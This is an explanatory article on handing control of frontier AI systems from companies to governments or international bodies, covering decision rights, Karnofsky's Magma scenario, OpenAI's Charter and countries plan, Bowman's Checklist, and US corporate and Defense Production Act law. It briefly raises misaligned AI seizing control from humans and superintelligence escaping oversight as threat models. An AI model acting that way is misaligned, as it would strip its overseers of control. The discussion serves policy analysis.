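# Handing control of a transformative AI system to governments or international bodies

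## What would it mean for a company to hand over its most powerful AI system?

Private companies build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, largely decide for themselves when to train a new system, when to sell it and which uses to forbid. Many people in the industry expect a later generation of these systems to be transformative, powerful enough to change the economy, science and the balance of power between states on the scale of an industrial revolution. Some also expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, warned that even a well-designed superintelligence might escape human control, The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*.

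A leading company that takes such warnings seriously could keep control of its system, share that control or give it up. A handover is a developer's voluntary transfer of decision rights over its system to a government, a group of states or an international body. Decision rights are the authority to decide whether to train, release, copy, restrict or shut down the system, and who may use it. A company can transfer all of these rights or only some, such as by giving a ministry a veto over release and keeping the rest. People who favour handovers tend to argue that no private firm has the standing or the means to manage something so dangerous. Opponents fear that the state would manage it worse, or would use it for war or to seize power.

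### What there is to hand over

The core of an AI system is a file containing an enormous set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and the finished weights are the trained model. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a strategy essay addressed to a cautious AI company, therefore puts protecting weights ahead of protecting research ideas, and also describes weights as easier to protect.

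A company may be unable to hand over the computers its AI system runs on, because it often does not own them. Anthropic rents much of its capacity. *Meet the Father of Claude*, a profile of the company by the investor InterCapital, lists an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips through the chipmaker Broadcom from 2027, and a contract with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus also records that contract, which either side can cancel. A company that rents on that scale could ask its suppliers to take on a government as their customer, but the suppliers could decline.

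People and methods are harder still to move. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who worked for some years on the technical side of a leading AI company, describes a business with no settled recipe for success. Some training runs disappoint, and staff have to study them closely to learn why, while some experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain. A company can copy its datasets, training routines and testing software onto a disk, but much of the most valuable knowledge is held by a few specialists who never wrote it down. They can leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements. jhallard gives the example of Meta, which hired top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had still not caught up with the leaders by early 2026. Customers' use of a product also supplies training data for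 the next model and the revenue that pays for it, so a recipient that closed the commercial business would cut off both.

For these reasons jhallard calls an existing model a "depreciating asset". In a thought experiment in which the US Department of War forces a company to supply its current model, jhallard guesses that the model would fall behind commercial rivals within a quarter and might trail what skilled hobbyists run at home within a year. This is a practitioner's estimate without supporting data, and the hobbyist claim may well be too strong. The estimate is also about keeping a lead over time. Someone who wanted the weights for one cyberattack next month would need almost no researchers and would not care how the model ranked a year later, so handing over the weights alone is still very dangerous even where it gives little lasting advantage.

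jhallard concedes another limit to the argument, which is that AI companies are trying to automate their own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under outside pressure, but one that runs on fifteen executives and an automated research pipeline is more like an ordinary defence contractor. Nobody inside the companies knows how far this automation will go. If a transformative system could do most of its developers' work, whoever received the file would also get the equivalent of much of the staff.

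### The predicament of a cautious developer

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the American foundation Open Philanthropy, considered what a careful company should do as it approaches transformative AI. His example was a fictional company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Magma also has a lead of six months to two years, during which there is little chance that anyone else will deploy a comparable system. It can use that time to make its own system safe.

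If Magma goes ahead, it may deploy a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) that takes control from humans. Karnofsky calls this action risk. If Magma holds back, a less careful developer may deploy a dangerous system instead, which he calls inaction risk. Because of inaction risk, Magma cannot solve its problem by stopping. Magma is interested in governments for the same reason, since a company can halt its own work but has no authority over anyone else's.

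Leading developers reason in much the same way today. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation to slow the most advanced AI work. He still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. But Anthropic has less time to work with than Magma. Amodei described American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart and called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", The Business Times reported. Advice that assumes a lead of up to two years may not suit a company with a lead of three months.

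In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma first works on alignment and on security against theft. It seeks deals with competitors, including mergers, that would ease the pressure to race, and it publishes what it learns about the risks while withholding anything that would speed up reckless rivals. Once it has a powerful and trustworthy system, it uses it defensively, for example to find and patch security holes or to detect misaligned AI that others have released. It keeps improving its systems so that the safe ones stay ahead.

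Alongside Magma, Karnofsky imagines a second hypothetical organisation, the International AI Agency (IAIA), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private nonprofit that companies choose to let in to an agency backed by a treaty. IAIA tracks every project that might produce transformative AI, presses developers to test properly, spreads safety methods and acts to censure or shut down dangerous projects. It also has milder means, such as an endorsement that might help a company recruit staff or obtain chips. Karnofsky mostly imagines an agency that has no fixed legal triggers and relies mainly on informal legitimacy. It employs very good people and argues its recommendations well, and governments follow them by default. A legislature could strengthen the agency by authorising the executive in advance to act on its formal advice.

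If dangerous AI systems are about to appear and safer ones cannot contain the harm, Karnofsky would have IAIA recommend (or require, if it has the power) that governments suppress AI development around the world, as they have suppressed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments might go as far as cyberattacks or a credible threat of military intervention. Only states can do such things, since neither Magma nor IAIA has an army, but Magma's systems might help them with surveillance or weapons technology. Karnofsky also warns that approaching governments is risky, because one that takes the message the wrong way may decide to deploy the most advanced AI it can before its rivals do.

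Magma keeps its system throughout this plan. Karnofsky gives IAIA the power to monitor and censure, and in the stronger versions to shut a project down, but not ownership of Magma's weights or authority to run them. He also assumes that both are good actors, meaning that they do what is best for humanity and see each other as doing so. He calls this setup relatively rosy and uses it to identify as many strategies as possible. Assuming good actors removes most of what makes a handover contentious. If the company is trustworthy and listens to the agency, it matters little which of them holds the weights. The difficulty starts when the company or the state distrusts the other with good reason.

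*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan for a developer also called Magma, doesn't include a handover either. It describes three possible outcomes for Magma. The company builds AI researchers good enough to replace its human ones, joins a long coordinated pause, or slows down alone and lets others overtake it, hoping the sacrifice will make its warnings credible. The plan recommends working closely with government agencies on security and briefly mentions a joint project, saying the same considerations would apply there.

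### Decision rights by degree

The word "nationalization" can obscure what is at stake, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which focuses on who has custody of a system, who can authorize its release, who controls access to it and who has the final say. These rights can change hands one at a time, and they form a rough scale.

| Degree | What the recipient gains | What the company still decides |
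|---|---|---|
| Information | Reports on tests, incidents and computing capacity | Everything |
| Test access | Permission to examine the system before release, or a place for its inspectors inside the company | Everything, including whether to act on the findings |
| Veto | Power to stop a release or a training run | What to build, and whatever the veto does not cover |
| Authority over use | Power to decide who may use the system and for what | Development and custody of the weights |
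| Custody | A copy of the weights on computers that the recipient controls | What it does with its own copy, and its next model |
| Direction | Authority over the staff, the research plan and the next system | Ordinary business matters |
| Full transfer | All decision rights, and the only copy of the weights | Nothing about the system |

Weaker arrangements than a full handover already exist. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters to the government. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites companies to submit their strongest models for federal review up to 30 days before release. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and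 the investor David Sacks called to object that its 90-day window would slow American companies in their competition with China. The order does not require a licence or give the government a veto, and The Cairo Review describes it as "state access without formal state control".

Amodei's November outline goes further, placing outside evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access" and letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of War quarreled over who decides how a model is used. Anthropic prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the department did not want a supplier to set such limits.

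It is not always clear who holds a given right. In June 2026 the US government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model that the company considered ready for release. Officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards, and public reporting suggests that they were alerted by Amazon's cloud business, which supplies Anthropic with computers. The Cairo Review found no settled rule on whether the government or Anthropic had the authority to decide, and it expects cloud companies to become a third party in such decisions.

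The scale also does not always run in order. A ministry might hold a copy of the weights but have no say over what the company sells. Shares fall outside the scale, since a government could own non-voting stock and collect dividends without deciding anything. Kalash (2026) suggests non-voting stock in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*

### Handover, regulation and nationalization

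Regulation can transfer some of the same rights. If Congress enacted Amodei's proposals, the government would gain a veto over release. Although Anthropic would have asked for it, this would still be regulation, because the law would bind every developer that met its criteria, willing or not, and a company could not negotiate its own terms or take the veto back when an agreement expired. In a handover, one company chooses to transfer rights over one system, on conditions it can try to set.

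A state nationalizes a company when it takes ownership or control of the company or its assets, with or without consent. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might come to control AI companies, gives the traditional meaning as bringing private assets under state ownership, but argues that Washington is more likely to gain influence gradually. Soft nationalization in this sense is control without ownership, through contracts, licences, security rules or orders. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* instead applies "soft" to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, which are closer to part-ownership. A claim that soft nationalization has already begun can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

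A handover differs from a forced nationalization in that the company consents, but consent comes in degrees. A company that approaches a government unprompted consents fully. The largest AI companies could not refuse the one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. The Department of War's threat in February 2026 to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, against Anthropic falls somewhere in between. If Anthropic had then offered its model, the agreement would have been recorded as voluntary. A useful test is whether the company could have refused and carried on much as before.

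The recipient may be a single national government, a coalition of states or an international body. A national government can offer police, courts, secure sites and an army, but it answers to only one country. A coalition pools money and territory, but its members would have to agree on where to keep the weights and who may use them. An international body has the strongest claim to speak for everyone affected, but it usually has the fewest resources. The IAIA that Karnofsky describes could carry out tests, and might exercise a veto if states backed it, but it would need computers and engineers before it could make use of a frontier system in its custody.

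### One company, one ministry, three transfers

Suppose a company has trained its most powerful model but not yet released it, and makes an arrangement with a ministry in its home country.

With test access alone, the ministry's experts can run the model for a few weeks, try to make it write attack software or plan a pathogen, and report what they find. They cannot copy the weights. The company gives up some secrecy and a little time, but it can still release the model the morning after it reads the report, and under this arrangement the ministry cannot stop it. The ministry can use the findings to warn hospitals and power companies or to ask parliament for stronger powers.

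A veto over release lets the ministry stop the company from selling the model, but the ministry cannot use the model, alter it or order the company to build a different one. The company can still run the model internally, where its most consequential work may be helping to build its own successor. Amodei's outline addresses this with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop the next. The veto also does not apply abroad, so the inaction risk from a careless foreign developer remains.

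If the company gives the ministry the weights and the staff and keeps no copy, the ministry decides who uses the model, whether the army gets it, and what the researchers train next. It can also drop the company's usage limits. Some of these were only contract terms, but others are refusals trained into the weights, which the ministry would have to train out. Karnofsky's impression in 2022 was that outsiders could do this fairly easily. The company can no longer switch the model off, though it can object, and it can sue if the agreement reserved any rights.

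Even after the company transfers its model and staff to a government ministry, the ministry lacks the company's customers and rented computers, so it has to find machines before it can run the model widely. The staff moved by agreement and can resign. If the twenty people who understood the last training run leave in the first month, the ministry will still have a very good model but no clear idea how to improve on it.

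## Have AI developers ever promised or planned to do it?

In 1934 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more. He feared what Germany might do with the idea. British law let a patent stay secret if its owner assigned it to the government, so Szilard offered his to the War Office, which replied in October 1935 that it saw no reason for secrecy. A few months later, after the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann spoke up for Szilard, the Admiralty accepted the patent and kept it secret until 1949.

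Szilard's invention was easier to hand over than an AI company's system would be. Nobody yet knew of an element that could sustain the reaction (physicists discovered fission only at the end of 1938), so the Admiralty had nothing to build or run and only had to keep the idea secret. Szilard also had no investors, staff or customers to satisfy. But he did have trouble getting officials to understand what he was offering, and anyone willing to hand over a new technology could face the same problem.

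The closest any AI developer has come to promising this is a sentence OpenAI published in 2018. The year before, its executives had discussed a very different way of dealing with governments.

### The countries plan

In 2017, while Amodei still worked at OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as its policy and ethics adviser. According to an April 2026 account in The New Yorker, Hedley presented ideas to the executives for how OpenAI might avert a catastrophic arms race. One was a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO to make sure that developers deployed the technology safely. Hedley recalls that Brockman did not understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept coming back to how the company could raise more money and win.

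Brockman's answer was that OpenAI could profit from the rivalry between states. China, Russia and other powers might, for instance, bid against each other for what it had. The magazine based this account on interviews and records of the time. Staff came to call the proposal the countries plan. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the goal was to set up a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party protects itself and all end up worse off. Every nation would have to fund OpenAI, because it would be dangerous to be the one that didn't.

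Hedley was aghast. He thought the executives were discussing what might be the most destructive technology ever invented and asking what would happen if they sold it to Putin. A junior researcher who heard the details at a company meeting thought the plan was insane. Executives discussed it with at least one potential donor, but later that month several employees talked about quitting, and the company dropped it. Hedley believed that Altman always gave more weight to the possibility of losing staff than to the possibility of a war between great powers. OpenAI denies that it took the plan seriously.

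Some caution about the witnesses is warranted because Clark later co-founded Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and Hedley was arguing for the proposal that lost. The denial and the story are also closer than they look, since the plan was short-lived and there is no sign that OpenAI signed anything with a government. Still, if executives presented the plan at a company meeting and then raised it with a donor, they had gone beyond brainstorming.

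It is unclear what the countries would have received for their money. Hedley describes a sale of the technology, while Clark mentions only funding, which a state could provide without gaining any decision rights. Either way, the plan was meant to finance OpenAI, and it bound nobody. Karnofsky worried that a company might accidentally frighten a government into racing, and the countries plan would have used the same fear deliberately. A government offered a powerful system would therefore have good reason to ask who else has received an offer.

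Hedley's idea was much closer to what people now mean by international control, but it seems never to have been carried out. The staff were able to stop Brockman's idea because they could leave.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the company would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else achieve this. In the Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promises that if another project shares its values, takes safety seriously and is about to reach AGI first, OpenAI will drop out of the race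 and help that project instead.

People often call this the assist clause, or "stop and assist". It applies only if the other project shares OpenAI's values, is careful about safety, is close to AGI, and is ahead of OpenAI. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The clause can only benefit a project, but its wording does not exclude one run by a government. If the United States merged its leading AI efforts into a single project and that project overtook OpenAI, the clause could apply. It could not benefit a ministry with no AGI programme of its own, or an international inspectorate such as Karnofsky's imagined agency, which would not build AI.

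The clause also applies only when OpenAI is behind. OpenAI would then stop competing and lend its staff and computers to the leader, which would become more powerful under the same owners. If OpenAI is ahead, it can keep the promise without handing over any control. The promise would therefore reduce the pressure that a close rival puts on the leader to cut corners, but it doesn't address whether the leader should stay in charge of its own system.

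Even where it applies, the clause leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and takes enough care, and it has to estimate the rival's chances of success, for which there is no agreed method. In 2018 it was natural to imagine one project pulling ahead of the others, but the leading American companies are now so close together that several of them could have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. It is unclear whether OpenAI would then have to assist all of them, and it could argue that none of them will get there first. Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and a company that believes this about itself will never conclude that the condition has been met.

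But an executive who wanted to keep competing could cite another principle in the same Charter. OpenAI wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affects society.

### Does the promise still stand?

On 26 April 2026, Sam Altman published new principles for OpenAI. Desmarais (2026) compared them with the Charter in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and concluded that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". The new text does omit that promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that OpenAI expected periods in which it would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before going further. He did not say what would trigger this collaboration, and a company can work with a competitor for a while and still compete with it.

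But Altman did not withdraw the Charter, and it was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. In the new principles, OpenAI also pledges to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. If it has abandoned the assist clause, it has not yet kept that pledge. It seems more accurate to call the clause dormant than repealed.

There is also a legal reason for caution. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit kept the power to appoint its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied before this could go ahead, and both included the Charter in their terms, but with different wording. The California Attorney General (2025) obtained a commitment that the corporation will publish the Charter, "which describes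 the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The only act this plainly requires is publication. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, lists a stronger condition, under which the corporation is "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out its mission.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, interprets the two agreements together as requiring OpenAI to adopt the Charter. However, its compliance checklist describes the commitment as a duty to publish the Charter, and marks OpenAI as compliant because the Charter is online. The campaign adds that OpenAI has given little public sign of how it now regards the assist clause. It wants OpenAI's first annual report on its mission to confirm that the commitment stands and explain what the company has done to prepare to carry it out.

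Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind the campaign, has argued that the two attorneys general could sue OpenAI over a breach of the agreements. To win a case about the assist clause, they would have to show that a particular rival met conditions that the Charter leaves to OpenAI's judgement, and that OpenAI then broke an agreement it had never drafted. A court would have little to base a ruling on. The clause may be more useful as a way to embarrass OpenAI, since a board that ignored a careful rival's clear lead would have to explain itself to officials who have its commitment in writing.

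Much would also depend on whether the company classifies the decision as a safety and security matter, because on those matters the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. A decision to stop racing for safety reasons seems to qualify, though a shareholder might well argue that it amounts to giving up a business. OpenAI has not said publicly how far "safety and security" extends.

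The structure OpenAI adopted in 2019 came closer to a planned transfer. As Whitmer describes it, the nonprofit alone was to govern AGI once it existed, and the licence held by Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, was to end at that point. This would have taken the most powerful system out of the commercial business at a stage fixed in advance, although control would have gone to OpenAI's own parent body, not to a state. Since the 2025 restructuring, the corporation may sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Whitmer calls the change a poignant loss for the public. It would also complicate any later handover, because a government that received OpenAI's system before 2032 would presumably have to deal with Microsoft too.

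### An end state from inside Anthropic

The clearest statement that a company should hand its biggest decisions to someone else comes from an employee. In September 2024, Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, his nonbinding best guess at what Anthropic or a similarly placed developer has to accomplish for superhuman AI to go well. Anthropic let him publish it, and he drew heavily on discussions with colleagues, but he wrote that it made no firm commitments on Anthropic's behalf and that most people there would disagree with at least a few major points.

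Bowman divides the work into three periods. In the first, the company's models are not yet transformative, a term he uses for AI that could replace people in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research. The company must stay close to the frontier, make its models safe enough to use for research, and protect their weights from theft. In the second, the models do much of the research themselves. Before this period ends, the company must have fully solved either the alignment of systems far more capable than people or a related problem whose solution also rules out a catastrophic loss of control. In the third, the models are broadly superhuman.

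He lists no tasks for that last period because he hopes there will be none. He thinks governments and other important organisations will probably be so involved by then that Anthropic will have few major decisions left to make. If the company still has such decisions, he says its primary objective should be to help place them with institutions or processes that have "the democratic legitimacy, and the wisdom, to make them well". He notes that some of these may not exist yet.

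This is a handover in substance, though Bowman does not use the word. He writes of passing on decisions, but doesn't say where the weights and staff would go or whether the recipient should be a national government or an international body. He asks for both legitimacy and wisdom, but gives no advice to a company that can find only one of them, for example if its choice is between an elected government that acts foolishly and a wise panel of scientists with no mandate.

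The timing of the transfer matters at least as much. By Bowman's own account, Anthropic will usually have made its most important decisions by the time the third period begins. It will have chosen how fast to build, what values and habits to train into its models, and whether its safety evidence was good enough to proceed. For readers who care about legitimacy, this is the plan's weak spot, because whoever receives control inherits the results of those decisions.

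Bowman does want outsiders involved earlier in decisions about whether a dangerous model is safe. Anthropic's board signs off on these decisions, and he thinks it will decide reasonably but may struggle to persuade others that it has. He writes that the obvious remedy is for the company to commit to deferring to particular outside organisations, possibly including government bodies, once they have enough technical skill. That would hand over part of the company's control, in a form close to a veto over release. He connects the idea to what he calls the LeCun Test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who doubts the dangers of AGI. Under this test, a safety policy should still reassure people if a company copied it and put a doubter in charge of it. In 2024 he regarded the lack of trusted outside judges as the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly address, because any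 judges it set up would have a conflict of interest.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on the essay when it appeared on an online forum. He summarised Bowman's exit plan as solving alignment perfectly and then handing things over to the government, and he thought this would be inadequate even if the alignment work succeeded. He worried that a government given an alignment method and no further instructions might, by default, build wildly superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

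Greenblatt thinks most of the danger comes from that step. He proposed that developers first build AIs about as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough for people to defer to them on hard questions. Those AIs would then have years to work on what should come next, and he suggested a delay of perhaps five years or more before anyone built something far smarter. He also wanted the plan written early because officials who suddenly found themselves in charge would ask for help from the people who had been writing plans, and might well adopt whatever those people had written.

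None of this is an argument for leaving companies in charge. Greenblatt's proposal depends on the state more than Bowman's does, because he would have the US government and its allies stop everyone from building AI that is qualitatively smarter than humans. He doubted that companies could do this by agreement among themselves. Another commenter thought the government would be neither willing nor able to enforce a worldwide halt, and saw no reason for that to change within five years. If that commenter is right, Greenblatt's plan also fails, for much the same reason as Bowman's.

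The main question is whether a government would use its new authority to go slowly. In 2026 Trump retreated from a 90-day federal review of new models to one of at most 30 days, which gives some support to Greenblatt's fear that it would not. But the pressure for speed came from businessmen, so the retreat gives little reason to think the companies would have been more patient.

Bowman could answer that his plan would not hand decisions to a government likely to race ahead, because such a government lacks the wisdom he asks for. It is unclear whether he would argue this. The answer fits his wording, but it leaves the company in control of the system until a better institution appears, and the company faces the same competitors in the meantime.

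### Altman on governments and AGI

Altman has come closer than other heads of leading developers to saying that a state should be in charge. At the end of February 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War, shortly after Anthropic had refused the military unrestricted use of its models. While OpenAI was renegotiating the terms, Altman answered questions from the public on X. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), his answers centred on the belief that a democratically elected government takes precedence over unelected private companies. He wrote that he was "terrified" of a world in which AI companies behaved as if they had more power than the government. At about the same time he said it might have been better for AGI to be a government project, but that he thought this unlikely.

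Altman's remark was notable coming from the head of OpenAI, but it committed him to nothing. He stated a preference about who should have built AGI and did not offer to transfer the system that OpenAI is building. Because he doubted that a government project would happen, he did not have to make such an offer. He also had an interest in sounding deferential, since he was settling a contract with the government at the time. His deference had limits. He kept at least one decision for himself by promising that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, on the ground that it would violate the Constitution. He also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

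By April his emphasis had shifted. Desmarais reports that Altman, on his personal blog, compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. On that view, a single government project would be a mistake because it would put one government in control of the technology. Altman's principles for OpenAI, published the same month, similarly said that a small handful of companies could hold power in the future or that people could hold it in a decentralised way, and that he preferred the second. He did not list a government as a possible holder. He wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and should not be "just made by AI labs", but he did not name any decision that OpenAI would give up or any body that would receive it.

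The two positions are consistent if Altman thinks that a government project would once have been the best course and that wide distribution is the best one left. He may also have changed his mind, or told each audience what it wanted to hear. For governments, the later text is a better guide to what to expect from OpenAI, because the company published it as a statement of how it intends to operate, though it reserves the right to change those principles.

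Industry leaders' proposals since then have fallen well short of handing over the AI systems themselves. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. The proposals Altman and Amodei made in November 2026 would give governments more say over what companies may build and release, but let the companies keep the model weights.

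## Could a company legally hand its system over, and could a state take it anyway?

A board that wanted to go further than these proposals and give up the weights would first have to deal with company law, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, is Delaware law.

### What directors may give away

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but they have wide freedom in how they meet these duties. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake in the decision and acted in good faith. A board could therefore give a ministry early access to a model, or even a veto over its release, and argue that avoiding a disaster protects the company's value.

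Giving the system away is harder to defend. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, who had adopted a takeover defence against their minority shareholder eBay partly to preserve the site as a community service. The court held that directors of a for-profit company cannot adopt a policy that openly puts other aims ahead of its shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's statute does let companies donate for the public welfare, help in a war or other national emergency, and do business in aid of the government. But courts expect gifts to be reasonable in size, and a gift of the company's main asset could count as waste, which only a unanimous shareholder vote can excuse. The company avoids most of this difficulty if the government pays a fair price.

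OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its charter. The law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. A board that gave up its system because it feared a catastrophe could probably meet that test. Members of the public cannot force a handover in court, because only shareholders may sue over the balance, and in an unlisted company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares.

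A full transfer would probably need a shareholder vote as well. Delaware requires holders of a majority of the voting stock to approve a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, after at least 20 days' notice. Giving a ministry a copy of the weights would probably not require a vote, since the company would keep its model and its business, but selling the only copy along with the staff almost certainly would.

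Lenders commonly forbid a borrower to dispose of major assets. If a company gives property away for less than it is worth and becomes insolvent, its creditors can ask a court to reverse the transfer. A developer that owed years of payments for rented computers could easily become insolvent once it had no product to sell. Cloud companies offer developers' models to their own customers under licence, and those customers could claim damages if the service stopped. A recipient that wanted the only copy would therefore have to settle with creditors and customers as well as the board.

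### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

OpenAI's nonprofit parent appoints the corporation's directors, so it could install a board that favoured a handover. But it owns a minority of the stock. At the restructuring in October 2025 it held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. If the deal needed a shareholder vote, the nonprofit would have to win over other investors, including Microsoft.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. On safety matters, OpenAI's directors consider only the mission, while Anthropic's must still balance it against profit, so on paper they have slightly less room to approve a handover. Anthropic has also said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so investors who saw a handover coming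 might try to do that first.

A stock market listing, reportedly planned for November 2026, would not in itself change the Trust or the directors' duties, but it would make a lawsuit much easier. In a listed public benefit corporation, shareholders need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue over how directors balance profit with the public benefit. For a company worth $500 billion, listing would lower the threshold from $10 billion of stock to $2 million. A listed company must also disclose most major agreements within four business days, and investors could sue if its prospectus had concealed a plan to give away the main product. A quiet handover is easier for a private company, so a board seriously considering one would have reason to settle the matter before listing.

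### Sending a system abroad

A transfer to the company's own government raises few export questions, but one to a foreign government or an international body might need Washington's permission. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences worldwide for exports of the largest models' unpublished weights. In May it announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it. Officials can still notify a single company that a particular export needs a licence, as they did in April 2025 with a chip that Nvidia was selling to China. A president who has declared an emergency can also block many transactions with foreigners.

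If the US government put the weights under export control, an international body would need clearance for much of its own staff, even if it kept the weights in New York. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Letting foreign inspectors question a model over an ordinary connection is easier, because the weights never leave the company.

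If a foreign government took control of the company itself, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, could review the deal and the president could block it. A company can therefore hand its system to a foreign or international recipient only if its own government allows it.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

If an American company refused to hand over its system, the government might invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Department of War threatened to use against Anthropic in early 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Title III lets the government pay companies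 to expand production. President Trump used Title III in October 2026, when he announced $150 million to increase fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

Neither title allows the government to take over a company. Title II of the original Act authorised the government to requisition property, but Congress let that title lapse on 30 June 1953, as Nicastro (2024) told a House committee.

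Whether the government could use Title I to obtain a model's weights is contested. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company must normally accept a priority order, but it may refuse one for an item it does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. It may also refuse a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models and keep the weights, so an order for access is easier to defend legally than an order for the weights. A company could argue that a model stripped of its safeguards is a product it does not supply, and that its usage limits are among its usual terms. The government could reply that these exceptions come from regulations, which it can rewrite. No court has ruled on the question for AI. A company that refused an order would be taking a risk, because wilful violation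 of the Act is a crime.

The Act might have more effect on a company's computers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the president can also control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If he directed enough computing capacity to a government project, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the effect would be close to nationalization without any change of ownership. The paper adds that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. To control the general distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption to the civilian market. That may be easier to show for advanced chips than for a file that can be copied.

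The Act is also temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives its expiry date as 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to 11 December. The president signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). At the start of December the Act was still in force but would expire within days unless Congress extended it again. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reported that Congress had still not agreed on spending totals for the coming year.

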